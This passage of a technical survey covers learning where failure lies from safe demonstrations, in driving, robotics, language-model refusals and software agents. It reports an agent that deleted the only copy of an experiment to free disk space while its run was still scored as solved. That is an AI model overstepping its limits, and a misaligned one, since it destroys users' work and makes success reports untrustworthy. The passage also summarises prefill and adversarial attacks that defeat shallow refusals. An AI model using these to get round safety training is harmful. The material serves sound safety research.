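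These examples show that the model can generate unusual scenes, but not whether it generates a collision when one should happen. Waymo also uses the model to test whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. An optimistic world model would be most misleading here, because it would tend to make the bolder choice look safe. The announcement includes no figures on how accurately the model predicts collisions.

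Wayve, a British company, makes a stronger claim for GAIA-3, its 15-billion-parameter world model. It says early studies found that simulated tests closely matched real driving results, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Agreement on ordinary drives would be little evidence that the model can predict rare crashes, so the claim is hard to assess without knowing how many of those results came from near the failure boundary.

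Broad pretraining may well help, since internet video includes crashes. But it was not enough for the surgical model, which also started from a general world model and still predicted success too often after fine-tuning on successes.

### What to check before trusting a simulator near failure

An evaluator should start with real crashes, near misses and routine driving from sources that the developer did not use for training, and report missed collisions and false alarms together, because either number can mislead by itself. On one group of robot tasks, Xu and colleagues found that a model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but also wrongly predicted failure for 99% of successes.

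Next, the evaluator checks whether the car in the video follows the path it was given. Software can measure this, as in the ReSim study, and it would catch the most common way Vista and GEM avoided showing a crash. It would miss a van that disappears from the video, so the evaluator also has to track the other road users.

Evaluators should then test the simulator on pairs of similar situations on opposite sides of the failure boundary. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for seven robot world models in *WorldFailBench*. They looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that made a policy's success rate drop sharply in a conventional simulator, and then measured the drop in each world model. On one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the size of the change. For driving, an evaluator could move a van closer in steps and check whether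 crashes begin at the right distance. Inserting hazards into real images is one way to build such pairs.

Even a simulator that passes these tests may not account for grip. Like a dynamics model trained on gentle stops, it may show the car braking as hard as the planned path requires, even on a road too slippery for that. Checking whether the car can follow the path requires a vehicle model and measurements of grip near its limit.

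Developers also need evidence from outside the simulator, especially if they train a policy in it. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) describe a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast, but passes its safety test because the test uses the same model. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use. They recommend continued field testing in which evaluators independent of the developer choose the test conditions.

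## Does the same gap appear in language models and agents?

Language models also learn from careful people. Companies teach models to refuse harmful requests partly by training them on answers that people have written, and people who mean to refuse do so in the first sentence. The model therefore gets no examples of starting to give harmful instructions and then stopping. Pomerleau found the same gap in demonstrations of driving, which didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

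The parallel with driving is limited because a language model that has begun a harmful answer can stop at any word, while a car two metres from a wall may be unable to avoid it. The model mostly lacks the habit of stopping, rather than knowledge of where the failure boundary is. The boundary matters more for agents (language models that use tools to act on computers) because some of their actions can't be undone.

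### Refusals a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced several known weaknesses of language models to this gap. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with safety training, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin an answer with a refusal.

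To find out what safety training had changed, they took harmful answers and compared the two models' predictions at each position k:

D(k) = Σ p_safe(v) · log [ p_safe(v) / p_base(v) ].

The sum covers every token v (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and both probabilities depend on the request and the harmful answer up to position k. D(k) is zero where safety training left the prediction unchanged. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

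A language model relies on pretraining, its initial training on a large amount of text, in situations where a cloned driving policy's output would be a guess. In that text, a passage that begins as instructions usually continues as instructions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces those that people prefer, does little to fill the gap. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom starts a harmful answer, so training can rarely penalise how it would continue one.

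Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. The other half of the time, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
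|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request contains text optimised to defeat the refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing tokens at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older model on ordinary requests fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Like Pomerleau's shifted camera images, the examples were artificial and easy to make, and nobody had to cause harm to get them. They worked best on the kind of failure they imitated. Further training on harmful data could still undo the model's safety training.

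### Why ordinary training stops there

Qi and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to what is missing from the data and feedback. Later work argues that even with many more refusals, ordinary training would teach models little about later tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that a base model can already finish a refusal once the refusal has begun. In two Llama base models, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions. Training changes a prediction less when it is already nearly right, so most of the learning happens in those first positions.

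Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the pattern to a training signal that weakens at later positions. They looked for tokens the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Lowering these tokens' scores as the model wrote cut harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2% in one test. However, this fix pushes the model away from the base model at every position, so it would probably work whatever caused the leftover preferences.

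Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a proof for training that minimises expected harm. Let h(t) be the expected harm of an answer, given its first t tokens. Position t then contributes

E[ Cov( h(t), ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens) ) ]

to the gradient, which tells training how to adjust the model. The average E covers the beginnings that the model itself produces. If the choice of token t makes no difference to the expected harm, the covariance is zero. So if the first few tokens settle whether an answer is harmful, later positions receive no adjustment from this objective, however long training lasts.

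That condition amounts to assuming that the model never recovers from a bad start. A model that sometimes recovers does get a signal, but the signal is weak if bad starts are rare, because the average gives them little weight.

Young's remedy adds a penalty whenever the model fails to begin a refusal after a harmful beginning. Past the point where harm is settled, the best policy under this penalty has a recovery probability p given by

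log[p/(1 − p)] = log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + β,

where p₀ is the base model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If p₀ is 1% and β is 5, p is 60%. If the penalty starts at 5 but weakens by 1% with each token, β is only about 1.8 at the hundredth token, and p is 6%. Recovery can therefore be reliable near the start of an answer and rare further in. The penalty also requires a supply of harmful beginnings, which ordinary refusals don't provide.

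### Bad turns later in an answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how well recovery training works after a long harmful opening. They gave models the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether a refusal followed. Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. A version trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time, a large improvement but much weaker protection than Qi and colleagues had measured after short openings.

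Lyu and colleagues varied the position of the harmful passage rather than its length. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and tested each version with 50 harmful tokens, placed either at the start of the answer or partway through a refusal.

| Additional training | Harmful answers, passage at the start | Harmful answers, passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
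| Recovery from the start of an answer | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 random positions | 11.0% | 3.4% |

As with DAgger, the models recovered best from the kind of error they had practised on.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that places models partway through a misaligned course of action. Newer models did better at not continuing it. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted a model's score better than size did, probably because of recent safety training. Most models still acknowledged the earlier misbehaviour less than 10% of the time.

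Some newer training methods also change where safety behaviour appears in a model's output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) presents a model that assesses each request before answering. Safety training changed its predictions throughout the assessment, rather than mainly at the first few tokens. Shallow refusal therefore seems to result from particular training methods rather than a fixed limit of language models. The evidence mostly concerns refusals in selected models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that it does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

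### Agents trained on successful runs

Engineers often train agents only on runs that completed the task. In such runs, an agent booking a flight enters a valid date and moves on. The training data never show the error message that follows an invalid date, or how to correct the date.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected some of the consequences missing from expert data. At each state in an expert's run, they had the model propose other actions, carried them out and recorded what happened. One version of the method trains the model to predict these results, then to imitate the expert. In the other, the model compares the results and explains why the expert's action was better, and the explanation becomes training data. Neither version needs a reward.

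Both improved on plain imitation in all eight environments, for each of three models. The table gives success rates for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, in a simulated online shop and in household tasks described in text.

| Training | Online shop | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Adds explanations written without seeing other actions' results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
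| Adds prediction of results | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Adds explanations based on observed results | 58.2% | 85.2% |

In the simulated shop, the method needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to outperform imitation of the full set. However, every alternative action started from a state on the expert's path. The model learned what a wrong click does, but it still learned to take only the expert's actions in the expert's states, and the training data included no examples of recovering from a wrong click. The method also requires carrying out the wrong actions, which is harmless in a simulated shop but not in a real bank account.

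Another approach uses failed runs that engineers have already collected. Ding (2026) notes in *AgentHER* that standard methods throw away 60% to 75% of the runs they collect. Suppose an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one priced just over the limit. The run fails the original request but would correctly answer one without that limit. In AgentHER, one language model writes a new request that fits what the agent did, and another checks whether the two match.

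Adding these relabelled runs raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone, across four models and two benchmarks. On web tasks, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 17.8% to 26.5%. The gain depended on the new request. Labelling the same attempts as failures added only 0.4 to 0.8 points over leaving them unlabelled, and both versions did worse than training on successes alone. Adding recorded crashes to a navigation robot's training data had not helped either.

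AgentHER gets more successes out of the data but does little to teach recovery. It discards runs with severe errors, and it improved results by only about 2 points on failures caused by tool errors, compared with 11 to 13 points on incomplete runs. An engineer could relabel a drive that missed its exit as a trip to somewhere else, but couldn't relabel a crash this way because it wouldn't satisfy any sensible request.

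### What agents do after a mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after an incorrect one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This looks like the compounding error of cloned policies, although some of the mistakes may cluster because agents make more of them on hard tasks.

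The study also found that agents can complete tasks while acting carelessly. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It finished the task, and the run counted as solved. An audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. Unlike a careful driver's log, a set of successful agent runs can contain serious failures labelled as successes.

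*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines individual errors instead of whole runs. It identifies 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. Agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically in two or three steps. On average, they corrected 71.9% of the errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Part of this difference follows almost by definition, since an uncorrected error can itself make the task fail. Correcting only some errors seemed to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected some and 20.6% when they corrected none.

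Duan and colleagues also found that after correcting one error, agents corrected a later one 76.0% of the time if it was of the same type and 47.5% of the time if it was of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time, and that this helps mainly with similar errors.

The same pattern could appear without any learning. Suppose agents correct half of all error types 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 55%. A type that an agent has corrected once is probably an easy one, so the agent will correct the next error of that type 77% of the time even if it has learned nothing. The study also counts a repeat of a corrected error as a new error, so some pairs of same-type errors are a single mistake that the agent fixed and then made again. To test whether agents learn from a recovery, researchers could start them just before the same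 error, with and without the earlier recovery in their history.

### Reading about failure and acting near it

Unlike most driving policies, language models are pretrained on many descriptions of failure, including accident reports, accounts of lost databases and advice on repairing mistakes. Reinforcement learning then lets a model act, make its own errors and learn which corrections work. Both stages should narrow the gap left by careful demonstrations.

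Reinforcement learning probably explains some of the improvement in newer agents, although the studies here don't isolate its effect. On desktop tasks where three models all made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8%. In the early-experience study, reinforcement learning reached higher success rates when it started from a model that had already been trained on the results of wrong actions. It did worst, and was unstable, when it started from a model with no training on demonstrations.

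Reinforcement learning can only teach recovery from errors that occur during training and affect the reward. The agent that deleted the experiment passed its final check, so a reward based on that check would have reinforced the deletion.

It's harder to tell how much reading about failure helps a model act when it is close to failing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a central debate over whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities or draws out ones they acquired in pretraining.

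Refusals are the clearest evidence that models can gain an ability from reading. The base Llama model could complete a refusal before any safety training, and 256 examples were enough to teach the safety-trained version to recover from short harmful openings. That version could presumably already write a refusal and only had to learn from the examples when to start one.

*Any-Depth Alignment* provides evidence that a model can have the relevant information without acting on it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' internal states partway through an answer. It distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, even in models that would have continued the harmful ones. A second experiment makes it more likely that the model itself can use this information, not only the classifier. Without retraining the models, the researchers inserted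 the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. With the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens, compared with less than 25% after 100 tokens without it.

An agent can notice a mistake without managing to correct it, or recover from one it didn't notice on its own. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed what the agents had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they got less useful feedback.

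In the online shop, explanations written without seeing the results of other actions made the agent worse, while explanations based on observed results made it better. But a small model wrote those explanations itself, and they may have contained invented facts. Reading accurate accounts of real failures might help more.

Even accurate accounts would leave out local facts. A model's training data may include many warnings that deleted files can be impossible to recover, but it won't show that a particular directory holds the only copy of an experiment. The agent has to check that before deleting the directory.

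None of these studies varied the amount of text about failure in a model's training data while keeping the rest of its training the same. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes adding regular safety reflection to pretraining, which suggests a way to run that comparison. Researchers could pretrain two models that differ only in whether their training text includes accounts of one kind of failure, ask both how to recover from it, and then put both in a situation where it has just happened. If the model trained on the accounts gave better answers but recovered no more often, the accounts would have improved its knowledge but not its actions.

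## What can be learned from the things experts avoid?

If a courier who knows a town well always avoids an alley that would save five minutes, something is probably wrong with the alley. Similarly, a log of careful work might contain evidence about danger even if it records no dangerous moments. This is the best argument against the claim that such a log can't show where the failure boundary lies.

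In inverse constraint learning, the learner receives safe demonstrations and the expert's goal, and infers what the expert was avoiding.

### Shortcuts not taken

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume the learner knows the objective the expert is optimizing, the system's equations of motion, and the start and goal of each task. If the expert took the best safe route under that objective, any better route that the system could physically follow must be unsafe somewhere.

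For example, a robot has to cross a building that has only two routes through it. One takes four steps and passes through cells A, B and C. The other takes eight steps. The expert wants to use as few steps as possible but takes the eight-step route, so at least one of A, B and C is unsafe. In a second task, the expert drives the robot from the same start through A to a charging point in B. A and B are therefore safe, so C must be unsafe, even though the robot has never entered it.

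To do this on a larger scale, Chou and colleagues give each cell z a value O(z), which is 0 if the cell is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. A computer then looks for values that satisfy

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration, and

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper route.

The method finds more efficient routes by random sampling. To test whether a cell must be unsafe, it sets the cell to 0 (safe) and looks for a solution. If none exists, the cell must be unsafe.

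The test used a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstrations, there were 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe regions.

| Safe demonstrations | Regions left, using demonstrations alone | Regions left, also using cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

In another test, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip on slopes that were too steep. The method recovered the exact slope limit from a single safe route. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), which describes a system for controlling robots with instructions in ordinary language, uses the same inference.

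The method can only identify unsafe cells within one step of a safe cell. To prove that a cell is unsafe, it needs a more efficient route through that cell whose other cells are all known to be safe. This may be enough to find the edge of the unsafe region, but it doesn't show what happens further in.

### A hole or a slope that leads to one

In the building example, cell C might contain a hole, or it might be a slippery slope from which the robot always slides into a hole further on, which would make C an unrecoverable state. Qadri and colleagues proved that safe demonstrations look the same in both cases.

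The proof compares two experts with the same goal. One avoids only the failure set, such as the trees in a forest, and the other also avoids all the unrecoverable states around the trees.

1. The first expert never hits a tree. It therefore never enters an unrecoverable state, because it would then hit a tree whatever it did. Its routes all obey the second expert's rule.
2. The second expert's rule includes avoiding the trees, so its routes all obey the first expert's rule.
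3. The two experts are therefore choosing from the same set of routes. Since they have the same goal, they choose the same ones.

A second theorem describes what an ideal learner would recover. The learner works out how the expert would behave if nothing were off limits, then trains a classifier to tell the states in that free behaviour from the states in the demonstrations. With unlimited data, the best classifier gives each state s the score

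c(s) = log [ ρ_free(s) / ρ_expert(s) ],

where the two ρ terms measure how often each kind of behaviour visits s. The theorem assumes that both kinds are somewhat random. The free behaviour has some chance of reaching every state, and the expert has some chance of reaching every state from which failure is still avoidable. The expert's term is then zero only in the failure set and the unrecoverable states. The score is infinite there and finite everywhere else, so the classifier finds the exact failure boundary of the expert's system.

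The theorem is consistent with the main claim, even though its demonstrations contain no failures, because its expert is not a careful operator. That expert visits every recoverable state at least occasionally, including those right next to the boundary. By contrast, if a driver at 15 m/s never comes closer than 40 m to an obstacle, the expert's term is zero for all the closer states. The classifier would then give them all an infinite score, whether or not the car could still stop.

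Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to get around a circular obstacle. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. The researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and compared the learned regions with unrecoverable regions computed directly. The learned and computed regions were similar for both cars, and the less agile car had the larger unrecoverable region. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations covered poorly.

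For a very agile system, the unrecoverable region is almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may have given the impression that the method identifies the obstacle itself.

### From a light car to a heavy one

The learned region depends on how the system moves, so it can be wrong for another system. Suppose a learner infers the failure boundary from a light car that can brake at 8 m/s². At 15 m/s, the boundary is 14 m from an obstacle. Engineers then use the learned constraint as a warning system in a heavily loaded car that can brake at only 4 m/s². When this car is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a stopped van, the constraint marks its state as safe, but the car needs 28 m to stop.

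A planner with an accurate model of how the heavy car brakes can prevent this mistake. It would predict that even full braking from 20 m leads into the region marked unsafe, so it would start braking at 28 m or earlier.

A constraint learned from the heavy car also transfers poorly to a light car. It marks everything within 28 m as unsafe at this speed, so a light car that follows it has to keep twice the distance it needs. If a van pulls out 20 m ahead, the constraint classifies a collision as inevitable, although the light car could stop with 6 m to spare.

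Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several systems that move differently and keeping only the states marked unsafe for all of them. For these two cars, that would give the light car's 14 m, which is still much larger than the obstacle. This method would recover the obstacle only if one of the systems were extremely agile. Similarly, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a goal learned from at least two experts whose systems move in sufficiently different ways carries over to any other system.

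### When the expert has other reasons

The learner can treat an expert's avoiding a shortcut as evidence of danger only if it knows what the expert wants. If the robot in the building took the long route to deliver a parcel on the way, its choice gives the learner no evidence about A, B or C.

The expert also has to be close to optimal. A driver who cared only about saving time would brake as late as the road allowed, so the braking point would show how much grip the road has. If a learner assumes this about the careful driver who starts braking at 40 m, it will conclude that the road allows only the 2.8 m/s² that the driver uses, when the true limit might be 8. The learner would then put the boundary at 40 m instead of 14 and would consider the car 20 m from the van unable to stop in time. If it counts all collisions as equally bad, it would have no reason to brake hard.

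Chou and colleagues allow for wasteful experts. If a demonstration with cost c may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best safe route, they count another route as unsafe only if it costs less than c/(1 + δ). This makes them less likely to mislabel a safe route, but they also identify fewer unsafe ones. In the building, if the expert might use up to twice as many steps as necessary, the threshold is 8/2 = 4 steps. The shortcut takes exactly four steps, so the demonstration no longer shows that anything is unsafe.

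The researchers also tested the method on people steering a car in a driving simulator. They treated routes that scored at least 10% better than the person's as certainly unsafe, and gave routes with smaller improvements a lower probability of being unsafe. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

Even an optimal expert reveals the boundary only if the task pushes the expert up against it. A standard result in optimisation, which Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use to infer constraints, makes this precise. Let c be negative in safe states and zero on the edge of the permitted region, and let λ measure how much the expert would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. At the best permitted choice,

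λ · c = 0.

An expert who stays strictly inside the permitted region has c < 0, so λ must be zero. The constraint had no effect on the expert's choice, which shows only that this state is permitted. If the careful driver's best compromise between time and comfort is to brake at 40 m, any grip limit above 2.8 m/s² would lead to the same behaviour. A learner that knows about the compromise won't mistake 2.8 m/s² for the grip limit, but it still can't work out what the limit is.

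Zhang, Chou and Chiu use only safe demonstrations. Their method learns how the system moves, simulates nearby behaviour that would earn more reward, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the constraint forbids. In simulated robot tasks, it learned safer constraints than earlier offline methods, which need additional data from policies that may break the rules. But like PROCO, it relies on a model of the system's motion learned from safe data. Its training objective also penalises |c| in the demonstrated states, which pulls the learned boundary towards the expert's path. This suits an expert who works at the limit, but if the expert keeps a wide margin, it can put the boundary too close to the path.

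Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use inferred constraints to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions only when they would be unsafe. They too warn that if the expert departs from the expected controller for reasons other than safety, the learner marks some safe states as unsafe. In four simulated systems, their filter performed about as well as one trained with the correct labels. But the experts there were controllers that followed a known plan except where safety required a change, so every departure was due to danger.

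A cautious behaviour policy can distort a learner's estimate of which states are recoverable, even when the learner knows what counts as failure. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-OCBF* that this happens when the learner judges recoverability only from the logged actions. A state from which only hard braking would avoid a crash looks unrecoverable if the log contains only gentle braking. Their method gives more weight to the best logged actions but deliberately avoids evaluating actions outside the log.

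A careful driver's margins may still carry relative information. Suppose the driver starts braking at 80 m on a wet road, and so decelerates at 1.4 m/s² instead of the 2.8 m/s² used on a dry one. If the driver always uses the same fraction of the available grip, the wet road has half the grip of the dry road. If a test then showed that the dry road allows at most 8 m/s², the limit on the wet road would be 4 m/s². The logs alone give only the ratio between the two limits, and that ratio is reliable only if the driver judges grip correctly.

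### A test with human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, tested several methods on demonstrations that people recorded by controlling simulated robots with a keyboard. Each task had 40 demonstrations, none with safety violations. The table shows the results for VICRL, an inverse-constraint method, and for an ordinary reinforcement learner with no constraint. A higher safety cost means more violations.

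| Task | Safety cost, no constraint | Safety cost, VICRL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 57.2 | 63.0 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
| Circle without crossing a boundary | 408.7 | 5.5 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 431.8 | 34.7 | −14.1 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 238.6 | 55.8 | −9.1 | 7.5 |

VICRL worked very well on the circling task, where the constraint was a simple boundary. On the first task, it earned almost twice the people's reward but had as many violations as the learner without a constraint, presumably because it still took shortcuts that the people had avoided. On the last two tasks, it reduced violations but failed to complete them.

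Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method gives a low value to states that look unlike the demonstrations, without trying to infer the constraint. Its safety costs ranged from 29.3 to 70.1, and it earned less reward than the people on three of the four tasks. All these methods trained in the simulator as well as on the demonstrations, so they could break the rules during training.

Some researchers also train on examples of what to avoid. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns safety costs by comparing a small set of unsafe runs with a large mixed set. The paper suggests recordings of drivers running red lights as one possible source of unsafe runs.

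### Detecting failures from successes alone

A less ambitious approach is to learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when the current run looks different. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector of this kind for robot arms that learn by imitation.

FAIL-Detect first gives each moment a score. In the version that worked best, a neural network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into normally distributed noise, Z. The score is ‖Z‖², which tends to be large when an observation is unlike those in training.

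The detector then compares the score with a threshold that changes during the task. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of other successful runs, using conformal prediction. This method guarantees that a new successful run under the same conditions will stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

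The tests of FAIL-Detect included four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to the other, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Some tests changed the conditions, for example by moving the camera up 10 cm partway through a run, crumpling the towel or using a towel of a new colour.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing would give 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use the best of several scoring methods in each setting, so any one method would probably score lower. On average, the fastest methods raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished. Some alarms came as the square slipped from the gripper or the hammer fell.

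This shows that successes alone contain usable evidence about failure. That evidence may still be too weak for a system that rarely fails. Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 fail, and the detector correctly classifies about 76% of failures and 76% of successes. It will catch about 38 failures and raise about 228 false alarms, or six for every failure it catches.

### Unfamiliar or dangerous?

FAIL-Detect measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which often accompanies danger but is not the same thing. On the real robot, with thresholds set under familiar conditions, it sometimes flagged nearly every run under new conditions, including successful ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found that setting the threshold from successes in the new conditions helped. They also note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

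*EqC* (2026) points out that robots often fail in familiar surroundings because an object slips or something blocks the camera's view, while an adaptable policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene on its own. It therefore judges a failure detector against whether the task failed, regardless of how unfamiliar the scene looked.

Other detectors look for additional signs of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a check for unfamiliar observations with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check whether a policy's successive plans agree and whether the task is making progress. Neither approach needs recorded failures. However, when Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested the check on successive plans, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared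 with about 0.04 for their own score, and it usually raised the alarm too late to be useful.

A robot arm can often stop safely when an alarm sounds, even if nobody knows what is wrong, but a moving car has to do something specific. When a van pulls out 20 m ahead on a dry road, avoiding a crash takes harder braking than any in the careful drivers' logs, so a detector would flag that braking as unfamiliar. A system that cancelled unfamiliar actions would then cause the crash. Pessimistic offline learning has a similar weakness.

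Ice could cause the opposite error. Suppose a car on an icy road can brake at only 2 m/s², so it needs 56 m to stop from 15 m/s. At 50 m from an obstacle, braking can no longer prevent a collision. But a detector that receives only speed and distance would not flag this state, because every careful driver in the logs was also travelling at 15 m/s at that distance. The first unusual reading comes at 40 m, when the driver brakes and the car slows less than it should.

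## How can near-failure data be made without real accidents?

Records of careful driving don't show whether a car can stop in 14 m, but engineers can test this on a closed track or in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody. They can also write a program that searches for situations a particular driving policy handles badly, and then train the policy on those situations.

### Why trials near the boundary are worth more

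Suppose engineers want to locate the failure boundary of a car travelling at 15 m/s. In each trial, the car brakes fully at a distance x from a foam obstacle, and they note only whether it hits the foam. Grip varies slightly from one stop to the next, so the probability of a hit falls gradually as the distance increases. A logistic curve describes this:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − θ)/s)).

At distance θ the car hits the foam half the time, and s sets how gradually the chance of a hit falls with distance. Suppose θ is 14 m, which the engineers don't know, and s is 1 m.

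Fisher information measures how much a trial reveals about an unknown quantity. For θ, one trial provides p(1 − p)/s². That is 0.25 where p is 0.5 and 0.001 where p is 0.001, a 250-fold difference. The standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.2 m requires total information of 25.

| Braking starts at | Probability of a hit | Information per trial | Trials needed | Expected hits |
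|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0 m | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | 50 |
| 16.2 m | 0.1 | 0.09 | 280 | 28 |
| 18.6 m | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 20.9 m | 0.001 | 0.001 | 25,000 | 25 |
| 40 m | 5 in a trillion | 5 in a trillion | 5 trillion | 25 |

Testing near the boundary greatly reduces the number of trials but not the number of crashes. The engineers need at least 25 crashes no matter where the car starts braking, so they have to run the trials where crashes are harmless. Better measurements can avoid the crashes altogether. If instruments record the deceleration, one full-braking stop on an empty track shows the grip of that surface.

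*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher information to argue that crash prediction has to learn from near misses. The paper estimates p, the probability of a crash at a single moment, rather than the position of a boundary. It shows that after N moments of driving, the relative standard error is at least about 1/√(Np). It puts p between one in a billion and one in a million. Even at one in a million, reducing the error to 10% takes at least about 100 million moments.

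One proposal is to count near misses as well as crashes, defining a near miss as a moment when a model's estimated crash probability is above some threshold. If crashes make up a share p of N moments and near misses make up a share α, the relative error would fall to about 1/√(N(p + α)). With p at one in a million and α at one in a thousand, a million moments would give an error of about 3% instead of 100%.

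However, the 3% applies to the combined rate of crashes and near misses. To get the crash rate, an analyst also needs to know what share of these events are crashes, and near misses alone don't show that. Li, Cao and colleagues themselves warn that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the correlation between such encounters and crashes varies from study to study.

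### Training on near misses as well as crashes

Near misses may be more useful for training than for estimating crash rates because, unlike crashes, they include a response that worked.

In July 2026 the University of Michigan announced a study that trained an automated-driving algorithm on both crashes and near misses. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing, so including them greatly increases the supply of dangerous situations. The method generates near-miss situations in simulation and gives them priority, according to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's summary, also titled *Self-driving cars*. One of the researchers had earlier co-written *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), which calls the scarcity of dangerous events among a vast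 number of possible situations the "curse of rarity".

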